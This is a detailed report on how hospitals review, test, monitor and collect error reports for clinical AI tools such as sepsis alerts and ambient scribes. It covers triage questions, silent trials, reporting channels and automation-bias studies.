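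Mount Sinai Health System in New York separates the testing of AI tools from the decision to use them. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, it has more than 100 AI uses, about a third of them developed in-house. An assurance lab tests the higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm, makes a recommendation to the governance team, and monitors the tools once they are in use. Lab staff may have to map the clinical workflow, design and run the tests, and set up the monitoring for a single tool, which is far more than committee members could do in 90 minutes a month. The testers still depend on ward staff to tell them which failures to look for.

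### Separate teams for deployment and oversight

Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to form two teams for each tool, with no shared members if possible. The deployment team includes one person who knows the clinical work the tool will change and one who knows the tool. For purchased software, some hospitals choose an IT staff member as the second person. This team documents the tool's risks, supplies test results and proposes how to monitor it. The oversight team decides which questions the evidence must answer and checks the answers. It may propose changes, and it reports to the review body.

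This advice comes from a September 2025 workshop and conversations with health systems. No comparison of hospitals supports it, but the reasoning is sound. By the time a tool comes up for approval, its deployment team may have spent months on it and will have chosen the measures others use to judge it. If the team tested the sepsis alert on all patients together and got a good result, it has little reason to test the surgical wards separately. Someone from outside the team can insist on a separate test. Under this advice, the Yale New Haven committee members who build and install AI tools would stand aside when the committee discusses their own tools.

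A small hospital may not have enough people for two teams. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, an earlier Duke paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group of six health systems and further interviews. It found governance teams of one to three people. Some of these teams relied on the developer's performance figures and concentrated on privacy, law and IT. They left local performance to informal pilots or a review after installation.

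Small hospitals can share the work of reviewing AI tools. *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026), guidance from the Department of Health in Victoria, Australia, allows small and rural services to set up joint oversight or rely on a larger partner. Each service must still approve its own costs, assess its own privacy and cybersecurity risks, and take clinical uses through its own clinical governance. A neighbouring hospital could therefore supply an independent reviewer, but the hospital using the tool would still have to approve it.

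### From request to triage

Suppose the emergency department asks for the sepsis alert, and the software will also show its alerts on the surgical wards. The first step is triage, in which reviewers decide whether the request deserves a review at all and how thorough it should be. The Victorian guidance provides five questions for this purpose, which reviewers answer in order:

1. Does the tool address a clearly defined problem that a specific department owns?
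2. Is there a plausible, measurable benefit within a reasonable time?
3. Can the hospital afford it, and do the expected savings or benefits justify the cost?
4. Does the hospital have, or plan to have, the data, systems and staff?
5. Is there an accountable executive or clinical owner, and are people willing to change how they work?

A "no" to any of the first four questions ends the request for now, while a "no" to the fifth pauses it until someone takes ownership. The emergency department could honestly answer "yes" to all five, but reviewers should also ask the surgical wards the fifth question, because their nurses will have to act on the alerts.

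Six more questions concern risk: whether the tool counts as a medical device, whether it supports diagnosis, treatment or monitoring, whether it automates a decision that a person used to make, whether it interacts directly with patients, whether it moves patient data in new ways, and whether it can change after installation. Reviewers may answer "unsure", in which case they should consult the relevant specialists early. The department has no set number of "yes" answers that automatically leads to a full review, but it requires a minimum evaluation even for low-risk tools. The sepsis alert supports diagnosis and probably counts as a medical device, so it would be a strong candidate for a full review.

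The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include health systems, patient advocates and companies, offers a finer scale. Its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) lists eleven characteristics that affect a tool's risk to patients, and reviewers rate each one as low, medium or high risk. The sepsis alert rates as high risk for closeness to the patient because clinicians use it in their own judgement. It rates as low risk for human review if a suitable expert always checks the alert before anyone acts on it, and as high risk for data transparency if the seller reveals nothing about its training data.

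Some reviewers reduce such ratings to one number. Joel Klein, the chief digital and information officer of Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, suggests scoring clinicians' concerns as 0 for none, 2 for moderate and 3 for serious, then adding up the scores (TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*). The total can mislead when several departments contribute to it. Two departments with moderate concerns produce a 4, while one department with a serious concern produces a 3, even if that concern is that the alert will cause harm on its ward. Reviewers should therefore show each department's score beside the total.

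### What each department knows

After triage, each department says what it needs to find out. The table gives examples for the sepsis alert.

| Who | What they know | What they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | How quickly they already recognize sepsis | Will the alert come before we have ordered antibiotics? |
| Surgical nurses | Which patients look ill after an operation but are recovering normally | Who will check the alerts at night? |
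| Laboratory staff | How long results take, and when a test or its format changes | Which results does the score depend on? |
| Pharmacists | Which antibiotics patients receive, and the harm that unnecessary ones cause | How will we notice if false alerts lead to needless treatment? |
| IT staff | Which version is running, and what happens when a data feed fails | Can we switch the alert off on one ward only? |
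| Data analysts | How reliably past records identify patients with sepsis | Which definition of sepsis will the test use? |
| Legal and privacy staff | What the contract lets the seller do with patient data | Must the seller warn us before changing the model? |

Analysts can calculate how many alerts a surgical ward will receive, but only the ward's nurses know whether anyone will have time to check them overnight. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, says in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that a nurse may see an effect on patient care or workflow that colleagues in other roles miss, while a physician may see an effect on clinical decisions.

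For a tool with many possible uses, such as a general-purpose chatbot, the deployment team has to decide which uses to permit before anyone can test the tool. Joyce and colleagues make the team responsible for assessing safety and performance across all the permitted uses, so a narrower range takes less work to review.

### Local testing and the silent trial

The deployment team then tests the alert on the hospital's past records and reports the results for each department separately. Next, it runs a silent trial on live data. Michigan Medicine's committee decides for each new request whether the tool should first run in the background, and it looks at the results after six months. It may run several similar models side by side, but it prefers to put only one into a given clinical workflow. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues,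 2026) reviewed published frameworks for governing health care AI and found that silent testing was a common recommendation.

Six months may be long enough for one department and too short for another. Suppose the emergency department treats 2,000 patients a month, 5% of whom have sepsis, and a surgical ward treats 150, of whom 0.5% have it. In six months the emergency department would see 600 cases. If the alert caught 480 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 83%. The surgical ward would see four or five cases. If the alert caught four out of five, its sensitivity would also be 80%, but the interval would run from about 28% to 99%.

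At a specificity of 90%, about 90 of the ward's 94 alerts would be false, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the positive predictive value would be only about 11%. The reviewers would therefore still learn that nearly all alerts on the ward are false, but not how many cases the alert misses. To find that out, they would have to extend the trial or combine data from several surgical wards that treat similar patients.

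A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts, so CHAI's sequence has a small pilot between the silent trial and wider use. Before the pilot begins, the hospital should decide what would count as success. Schwamm compares this to naming the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance. He also reports that in the year after Yale New Haven adopted a tool that flags deteriorating patients, deaths in its hospitals fell significantly, but he says it is hard to tell whether the tool was responsible. Starting a pilot on some wards earlier than on others would give reviewers a comparison, although a small pilot may not include enough deaths to show whether the tool reduces them.

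Generative tools need a different kind of trial. In a silent trial of an ambient scribe, physicians could write their notes as usual while the scribe produces drafts they do not see. Reviewers could then compare both versions with the recording. Patients would have to know about the recording even though the drafts are not used in their care. The hospital also has to define which of the scribe's functions count as documentation. The Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) accepts an approved scribe if clinicians review, edit and approve everything it writes. If the scribe begins to suggest diagnoses or treatments, the hospital must reassess it, and the rules for medical devices may apply.

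### The monitoring plan, the conditions for pausing and the decision

Before approval, the deployment team also proposes how the hospital will monitor the tool once it is in use. Joyce and colleagues advise setting measures and thresholds for falling performance, errors and safety events, and planning what staff will do if the tool is switched off. Lower-risk tools may need only user feedback and an occasional review.

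For the sepsis alert, the plan might require IT staff to pause it on a ward if its positive predictive value falls below half the trial result for two months in a row, if a laboratory feed fails, or if the seller installs a new version without notice. During a pause, nurses would go back to screening patients by their vital signs. The plan should specify who can order a pause at night, because the review body's next meeting could be weeks away. It should also include steps to keep the old screening method in working order, because a ward that has relied on an alert for two years may have nurses who have never screened patients without it.

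The plan lists the people responsible for the tool. At Duke Health, these are a clinical owner and a model owner, who answers for the software. A clinical owner from one department cannot easily see how staff use the tool in another, so if the clinical owner of the sepsis alert is an emergency physician, a surgical nurse might be the contact for the wards.

The oversight team then reports to the review body, which can decide separately for each department. For example, it could approve the alert for the emergency department, continue the silent trial on the surgical wards for another six months, and ask the seller whether the hospital can set a separate threshold for those wards.

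Parker and colleagues found that health systems differed in who made the final decision about a tool. In some, the person who paid for the tool decided, and the review only informed that choice. In others, the review group or senior executives decided. If the review group can only advise, a department may buy a tool despite the group's objections, so the hospital should settle who decides before the first disputed case.

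### Where the process breaks down

Requests easily back up when a single committee reviews them all, and Safdar calls such a committee a "choke point". Jon McManus, chief data and AI officer at Inova Health in Virginia, told TechTarget that Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more each month. If a committee with Michigan's timetable received 12 requests a month, it would have seven and a half minutes for each. If all 12 went through a six-month silent trial, 72 trials would be running at any time, about as many as the features Inova now uses. A committee can therefore fully review only a minority of tools, and triage has to correctly identify which ones need it.

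Inova used to track its tools in Word documents and spreadsheets. It is now developing a shared monitoring platform with a company, Signal 1, and Mount Sinai is testing whether the same platform can shorten its assurance work. McManus estimates that standard sets of measures cover about 95% of what a team typically needs to monitor a tool, and the team adds the rest. Inova has an interest in the product as its co-developer. The 95% is also a share of measures, not of failures, so the remaining 5% could include the measure that matters most on a surgical ward, such as how many alerts the night nurse can check.

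Some tools bypass review. Parker and colleagues report that hospitals find it difficult to notice when a seller adds AI to software the hospital already owns, or substantially changes an AI tool. Missing such a change can be dangerous. The second Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a hospital that upgraded from the first version and kept its old threshold would in effect be using an untested tool.

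The Victorian standards require hospitals to evaluate software with newly added AI as if it were a new product. In one worked example, a hospital adds an algorithm to a portal for managing patients after surgery so that the portal warns clinicians when a patient deteriorates. The portal becomes a medical device, and the hospital may not use the new function until it meets the national rules for such devices. The requirement to evaluate added AI only helps if somebody notices the change. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to require sellers to notify them of version changes that may affect safety. Hospitals can enforce this, but they depend on the seller to recognize which changes those are.

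The people who use a tool most may also be missing from its review. Michigan gives nursing informatics a vote, but an informatics nurse may not work on the ward that will receive the alert. Lee recalls that when CHAI's guidance was being written, participants had to make sure it explicitly named nurses among those who should take part. He recommends advisory councils and focus groups, which would suit staff who cannot leave a ward for a 90-minute meeting. Patients are harder to include. Health systems told Parker and colleagues about legal and practical obstacles to showing outsiders the full review, and some consulted existing patient committees or ethics specialists instead.

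### Central control or local decision

The best argument for central control is that patients and software cross departmental boundaries. When a patient moves between the emergency department and the surgical ward, neither can decide alone what the sepsis alert should mean. A central body can compare departments, hold them to the same standard and stop them from buying similar products. It also makes better use of scarce expertise, which may be why smaller health systems, and those with less AI expertise, generally chose central assessment in the study by Parker and colleagues.

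Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, ask why thousands of health care organizations should each do the same evaluation when hospitals rely on state licensing agencies to establish a physician's basic competence. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these cannot carry out an independent bias audit. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant sellers. Outside laboratories could spare hospitals much repeated work, such as checking a seller's methods, but each hospital would still have to test the tool on its own patients, given the differences between hospitals in the sepsis studies.

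Letting each department choose its own tools is faster, and it leaves the choice to people who understand the work. Radiologists can judge an image-reading tool better than a committee on which they have one vote in nine. Clinicians who chose a tool themselves may also be more willing to monitor it. But a department that wants a tool is in a poor position to judge how it will affect other departments, and it may have too few patients to reveal a rare fault.

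These arguments apply to different tools, so a hospital does not need one rule for all of them. It can let radiology decide on software that only radiologists use, and let the central body decide on tools that many departments share, such as a sepsis alert or a scribe. Both kinds should go into the same inventory so that the central body at least knows they exist. Parker and colleagues found that some health systems already work this way, while others centralize the legal and privacy checks and let each site check performance. Dividing decisions this way works only if the hospital knows who uses each tool. For example, an image-reading tool affects more than radiology once its findings reach the emergency department before a radiologist has looked at them.

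### What outside bodies ask of hospitals

In the United States, the main guidance comes from CHAI and the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor. They published joint guidance in 2025, and CHAI (2026) followed it on May 27, 2026 with playbooks in eight areas: policy, organizational structure, resources, management of a tool over its lifetime, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and training. More than 150 people working on health AI took part in the workshops used to develop the playbooks. CHAI advises hospitals to appoint a lead, form a committee with members from several functions, create a formal intake process, and define who can escalate or override a decision. It expects each hospital to adapt the playbooks to its circumstances.

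Five days later, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. Its standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency and training. The programme does not certify individual AI products. The Joint Commission's leaders told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's governance body, but decided against it because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also do maintenance work. This makes the certification attainable for small hospitals, but it also means that a certificate does not guarantee that a nurse, or anyone else from the wards, took part in the reviews.

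Hackensack Meridian, which has 18 hospitals, received the first certificate in late July 2026, within three weeks. Klein told TechTarget that the Joint Commission chose whom to interview and which tools on the inventory to assess, and examined how the health system evaluated its tools and scored their risks. Such a visit can show that a hospital has a review process and that staff can explain it.

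Certification shows that a hospital has a process for managing its AI tools, but it does not show that patients are safer. A hospital could show a surveyor a named owner, a completed risk form and a monitoring plan for its sepsis alert while surgical nurses continued to dismiss nearly every alert. Researchers would have to compare patient harm before and after certification, or between similar hospitals with and without it, to show a benefit, and the programme is only four months old.

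The guidance may affect lawsuits before it changes clinical practice. Palmieri and colleagues expect it to influence what judges regard as reasonable care. A physician who is sued could use it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. A hospital that could not afford to follow the guidance would be in a difficult position, although courts may take its resources into account.

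The Victorian Department of Health's guidance is more specific about who takes part. It leaves the structure to each health service but lists ten areas of expertise that the service must be able to draw on, through members or advisers. These include clinicians suited to the tool's intended use, consumers, risk management, law, ethics, and workforce change and training. Aboriginal representatives should take part where a tool uses Aboriginal data or may affect Aboriginal communities. The list does not mention nurses separately, so a service could meet the clinical requirement with physicians alone.

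In the European Union, hospitals will have legal duties as deployers, organizations that use an AI system in their work. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act (2024), deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In the original Act, this group included many medical devices.

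## How problems seen on the wards reach the reviewers

Once a tool is in use, the reviewers depend on ward staff to find failures that testing missed. Hospitals can collect reports of these failures through at least five channels, which miss different problems.

### Five channels

| Channel | What goes in | Who reads it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report with an AI flag | A written account of a harm or near miss | Patient safety staff and an AI reviewer | Events in which nobody suspected the tool |
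| One-click rating beside the output | A thumbs up or down, sometimes with a comment | AI governance staff or the seller | Errors the user did not notice, and alerts that never appeared |
| Usage and override logs | Each output and what the user did next | Data analysts | The user's reasons |
| Scheduled samples | Outputs that clinicians compare with the patient's record or a recording | The clinicians, who report to the review body | Rare faults, and trouble with operating the software |
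| Ward visits by informatics nurses | What staff say about the tool and how they work around it | The nurses, who pass it on to IT and the reviewers | Shifts and wards that nobody visits |

A safety report is the fullest account of a single event, but reviewers can use it only if they can trace the event to a particular tool. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* compares AI failures with adverse drug reactions. A drug report gives the product, dose, batch number and dates, along with the patient's other treatments and the circumstances on the ward. An equivalent AI report would give the tool, its version, the time, what the tool displayed and what staff did next. Automatic logs can supply much of this, but according to the article, they may omit the clinical setting and be hard to interpret.

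Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs up or thumbs down button for outputs that seem inaccurate or strange. Clicking it takes a second, so staff can flag small oddities that nobody would write a report about. However, if a patient develops sepsis and the sepsis alert doesn't fire, the nurse has nothing to click. This is a serious gap, given that the first Epic model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The hospital will learn of these missed cases only if somebody reports the late treatment or an analyst compares the alerts with later diagnoses.

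Logs cover every use of a tool, including those staff didn't think worth reporting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Researchers often measure these edits by edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the message sent. This doesn't show how much an edit matters, since rewriting a greeting produces a larger edit distance than correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg. A draft sent unchanged may have needed no edits, or the clinician may not have read it. Override logs have a similar weakness, because dismissing a false sepsis alert leaves the same entry as dismissing a correct one.

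Scheduled samples do not depend on users noticing errors. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US health system MedStar Health, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that its evaluations of AI scribes found multiple errors in each patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information, and others included information that did not belong there. Duke Health also found gaps in AI-drafted replies to patients, although the replies did well on tone and readability. Users can easily overlook an omission in a fluent draft, but a checker can find it by comparing the draft with the recording.

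Visits to the wards can reveal problems that staff have grown used to. *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that informatics nurses at South Shore Health, a single-hospital system in Massachusetts, regularly visit inpatient and outpatient units to catch technology issues early. A visiting nurse might see, for example, that a surgical ward has moved the screen with the sepsis alerts to a corner where nobody looks at it. The article gives no figures on what the visits have found.

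### Duke Health's procedure

Fleisher and Economou-Zavlanos (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Be Regulated Using Current Patient Safety Procedures*, made the case for using the safety procedures that hospitals already have. Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina with more than 100 algorithms under its AI governance, has built its own procedure in this way. Joyce and colleagues describe these steps:

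1. A member of staff, typically a user of the tool or someone in patient relations, files an ordinary safety report and uses the AI flag to mark it.
2. An AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review of the event. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner to find the root cause.
3. The clinical reviewer records the details, severity, cause, remedy and potential for harm, even if no harm occurred. This record goes into both the safety reporting system and a separate log of AI issues.
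4. The two owners carry out the remedy. High-severity events go to the leaders of AI governance if necessary.
5. The separate log also takes in concerns that are not safety events, such as poor usability, unfairness or a bad fit with the workflow.
6. A dashboard shows trends in issues, safety events and high-severity events by tool, location and severity, with categories for harm, mitigated harm and near misses. The AI governance, patient safety and quality committees all receive this information.

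If a pharmacist catches an invented allergy in a draft note, the error would enter at the first step as a near miss. A complaint that the scribe takes too many clicks would go straight to the log. Keeping both in one place is useful because a minor annoyance can become dangerous. If the extra clicks lead physicians to sign drafts without reading them, the complaints may arrive months before a patient first receives a wrong dose.

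Duke has published no figures on how many events the flag has found or missed. Healthcare Innovation reports that Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI governance programme, told an audience in March 2026 that Duke was "introducing" the flag. So Duke had had little time to collect figures by then. Economou added that Duke had opened a central inbox for less serious concerns.

MedStar has a similar mechanism, but Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame something other than the AI. MedStar is therefore working toward a recurring assessment of each tool. Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems instead have governance staff or an AI specialist in the patient safety team review every report that may involve a clinical AI tool. This could catch reports where staff left the flag blank, provided that the person who sorts them knows which tools each department uses.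 A hospital could make the sorting easier by having the reporting system list the AI tools that ran on the patient's record that day.

### An AI agent built into a record system

The most detailed published example of several channels working together comes from a company, Canvas Medical. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tool Hyperscribe, which listens to a visit and turns the conversation into structured entries in the patient's chart, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Canvas also sells the record system, funded the work and employs or contracts four of the nine authors. The users worked at practices with Canvas's record system, and the paper does not say whether any of these were hospitals.

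| Channel | How much it collected | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' comments during or after visits | 107 entries, September to December 2025 | 42 on missing or incomplete chart entries, 22 on session controls and workflow, 18 on too much or too little detail, 8 on confused speakers, 26 positive |
| Test cases with clinicians' scoring criteria | 823 cases and about 57,000 notes from seven versions | Median score of 84% for the first version and about 94% for the last |
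| Technical monitoring during the tests | Errors in each attempt to generate a note | An error in 6.6% of attempts, with 99.6% completed after automatic retries |

Some comments fell under more than one theme. The company also recorded about $25,000 in computing costs and 919 hours of clinicians' time.

The test cases were a large, repeatable sample. Two clinicians independently read each case, picked the best and worst of several Hyperscribe outputs, and wrote weighted criteria for a good note. A language model then scored new notes against these criteria. The researchers accepted a set of criteria only if the best note outscored the worst in all three scoring runs. Clinicians took about 18 minutes per case. A simple check of a draft should take less time, but even at nine minutes per draft, six departments that each check 60 drafts a month would need 54 hours a month in total.

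The developers used the comments to fix specific problems. One clinician wrote that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as hers. The developers traced this to a vague instruction to the language model, rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Only two similar complaints followed. Others complained that the treatment plans were too short, so the developers changed how the software detects instructions in a conversation and let users specify the style they wanted.

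Another user could not stop a recording while it was paused, and the developers redesigned the controls. The test cases could not have revealed this fault because they began with a finished transcript.

Shah and colleagues take the changing mix of comments as evidence of success. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. These percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Readers also cannot tell how often the software made errors, because the paper does not give the number of visits. Clinicians who had lost patience with the software may have stopped commenting.

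The test scores are better evidence that the notes improved, but they do not show that the comments caused the improvement. Across the first four versions, which differed mainly in their instructions and structure, the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. It rose to about 95% when the company moved to newer language models, and the researchers conclude that the newer models contributed more to the gain than the other changes did. Repairs prompted by comments may still have helped users in ways the scores did not measure.

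If a hospital leaves this work to a seller, the seller also decides what counts as a fault. Of the 19 investigation outcomes the paper lists under its themes, six are improvements to the software and seven are "customer education", meaning the software worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. Such a mismatch can still be dangerous, because a physician who wrongly expects the software to fill in a field may leave it empty. The hospital therefore needs to keep its own copy of the comments and judge their severity itself.

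### What searches of existing reports have found

The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a preliminary search of the safety reports that health care facilities file with Pennsylvania. In most events in its limited sample, AI detected a problem or helped prevent one. For example, it found abnormalities that a person had missed on scans, or warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, though staff often could not reach the patient before the fall.

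AI caused or contributed to only a few of the reported events. In some, it misread an image. In another, a new program for a monitoring device sent so many notifications that staff were late to find an urgent one. The Patient Safety Authority warns that the true number could be higher because reports may not mention AI or name the product. It now asks reporters to write "AI" in the narrative, name the software and describe the full context.

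National reports on medical devices have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse events, nearly all of them malfunctions, with 30 injuries and one death. The events involved only 36 devices. The other 655 may have been safe, little used or poorly reported, and the counts alone cannot show which. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found that much of the information in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of such reports was missing, vague or inaccurate, and that the reports did not cover risks from a model's training data.

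### Why staff and patients do not report

The AMA's survey of physicians showed that some staff do not know which AI tools their workplace offers. Those who do know may still not connect a tool with an adverse event. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to make that connection as one reason that problems with medical devices in general are poorly reported. It also lists not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting, which can stem partly from fear of blame.

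Patients and families are often among the first to notice harm, but most clinical AI is invisible to them, as Joyce and colleagues point out. A patient may complain that a nurse came late without knowing that the nurse was waiting for an alert. Patient relations staff can set the AI flag on such a complaint only if someone has told them which tools the ward uses.

People also stop reporting if nothing seems to happen afterwards. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* notes that several publications cite a lack of direct feedback as a reason for under-reporting. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, sends its investigators' findings to each person who reports a problem to its network. In August 2026 it announced that the network, which covers medical devices and other technology, now explicitly accepts reports of suspected AI errors. An outside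 network can connect similar faults at different hospitals, but it cannot replace a hospital's own reports, because it receives only the cases that people choose to send.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and people with an interest in AI errors may have been more likely to answer. It is still striking that about a third were unsure, since many respondents work in the offices that would normally receive such reports.

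### Errors that users accept

A physician who believes a wrong output has no reason to report it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial of how strongly such errors affect AI-trained physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group an answer came from.

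This trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so good advice may account for part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this is probably an odds ratio, because an accuracy above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

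Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to daily work, in which primary care physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The epocrates summary reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a group of only about 20. Ratwani gives a figure of 75% for what appears to be the same study.

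An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
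|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers did not use a real product and set the share of wrong suggestions themselves, so these percentages do not predict how often radiologists would err with a particular tool. A more recent simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), gave physicians suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and also reports a sign of overreliance.

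Evidence from real care is less clear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether physicians adopted a chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It makes widespread copying unlikely, but the overall pattern of notes would hardly change if physicians accepted a few wrong assessments. The experiments measured those cases, so the two kinds of result are compatible.

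*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that users defer to the AI more when its output is hard to check. A ward with many junior physicians and little time for checking could therefore have the most undetected errors and file the fewest reports.

The losses at each stage compound. Suppose an ambient scribe makes 100 serious errors in a month and physicians notice a third of them, as they did with the erroneous messages. If they correct the draft without reporting the error nine times out of ten, about three errors are reported. If half of those reports mention the scribe, the reviewers will hear of one or two. The last two rates are invented, but a hospital can estimate its own by checking a sample of drafts for errors and looking for matching reports.

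### Ten reports from one ward and none from another

Wards may file different numbers of reports simply because some use a tool more than others. Suppose the geriatric ward files ten AI-flagged reports about the scribe in three months and the surgical ward files none. If the geriatric physicians used it for 4,000 notes and the surgeons for 100, the geriatric ward filed 2.5 reports per 1,000 notes. At the same rate, the surgical ward would have a 78% chance of filing none.

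If the surgeons had also used the scribe for 4,000 notes, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference in reports, but errors might still be equally common on both wards. Reviewers could check 200 drafts from each ward. If they found four serious errors in each sample, they would estimate about 80 serious errors per ward over the three months. The geriatric ward would then have reported about one in eight, and the surgical ward none. These estimates are rough, but reviewers would have reason to examine the surgeons' reporting rather than the geriatric ward's scribe.

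Joyce and colleagues say that Duke's dashboard shows normalized counts, meaning counts adjusted for scale, but they don't say which measure of scale Duke uses. The right measure depends on the fault being counted. Reviewers should divide false sepsis alerts by the number of all sepsis alerts, and missed cases by the number of patients with sepsis.

Sometimes a ward files no reports because nobody there has noticed a failure. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart alarms one Sunday night. She sent test pages to her colleagues, found that their pagers weren't working either, and alerted the nursing supervisor. The whole hospital had lost its pager alarms, but no other unit had reported it. The pagers did not involve AI, but a sepsis alert that has lost its laboratory feed could also fail without anyone noticing.

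Economou warns in Healthcare Innovation that AI can repeat one error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it. A single report can therefore justify a search across the hospital. If one physician reports that the AI scribe recorded a father's illness as the patient's own, analysts can search notes from other visits where relatives were present for the same mistake. They can then bring the original case and the number of similar ones to the AI morbidity and mortality review.

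## How departments review a single AI error together

In an AI morbidity and mortality review, people from several professions reconstruct one error or near miss. The format comes from surgery, where teams have held morbidity and mortality (M&M) conferences for about a century. Morbidity means illness or injury, and in these conferences it mostly refers to complications of treatment.

### The surgical conference

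In the early 1900s Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, introduced "end-result" cards that made each surgeon's outcomes public. General surgeons and anaesthetists were among the first to discuss complicated cases at regular meetings, as de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming recount in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (2023). US training programmes for physicians have had to hold such meetings since 1983.

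In 2019, Mayo Clinic's family medicine department, which has 62 sites in three states, started holding quarterly morbidity and mortality conferences, described in *Using Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to Drive Quality Improvement and Reduce Errors* (Lai, Horn and colleagues, 2023). An eight-person board votes on which cases to present and brings in pharmacists, nurses and social workers when needed. At the one-hour meeting, a moderator spends five minutes on the ground rules, a clinician close to the case describes it for 25 minutes, and the board, invited experts and audience analyse it for another 25. The board then takes its recommendations to the department's leaders, who decide what is feasible.

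In one of these cases, a woman's colonoscopy found a mass in her rectum. Her physician left the practice at about that time, several people handled her results, and a new record system showed the colonoscopy and biopsy reports separately. Somebody mistakenly told her to repeat the test in three years. Eighteen months later she had invasive cancer. The board and audience proposed a standard template for endoscopy reports and direct contact between the endoscopist and the primary care clinician about urgent results. Reviewers looking for a culprit might have stopped at the person who gave her the mistaken advice.

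Many conferences still focus on individuals. De Vos and colleagues cite a paediatric surgery department that restructured its conference to find faults in the system. The department still attributed 79% of failures to individuals, down from nearly all before the change.

### The five steps of an AI review

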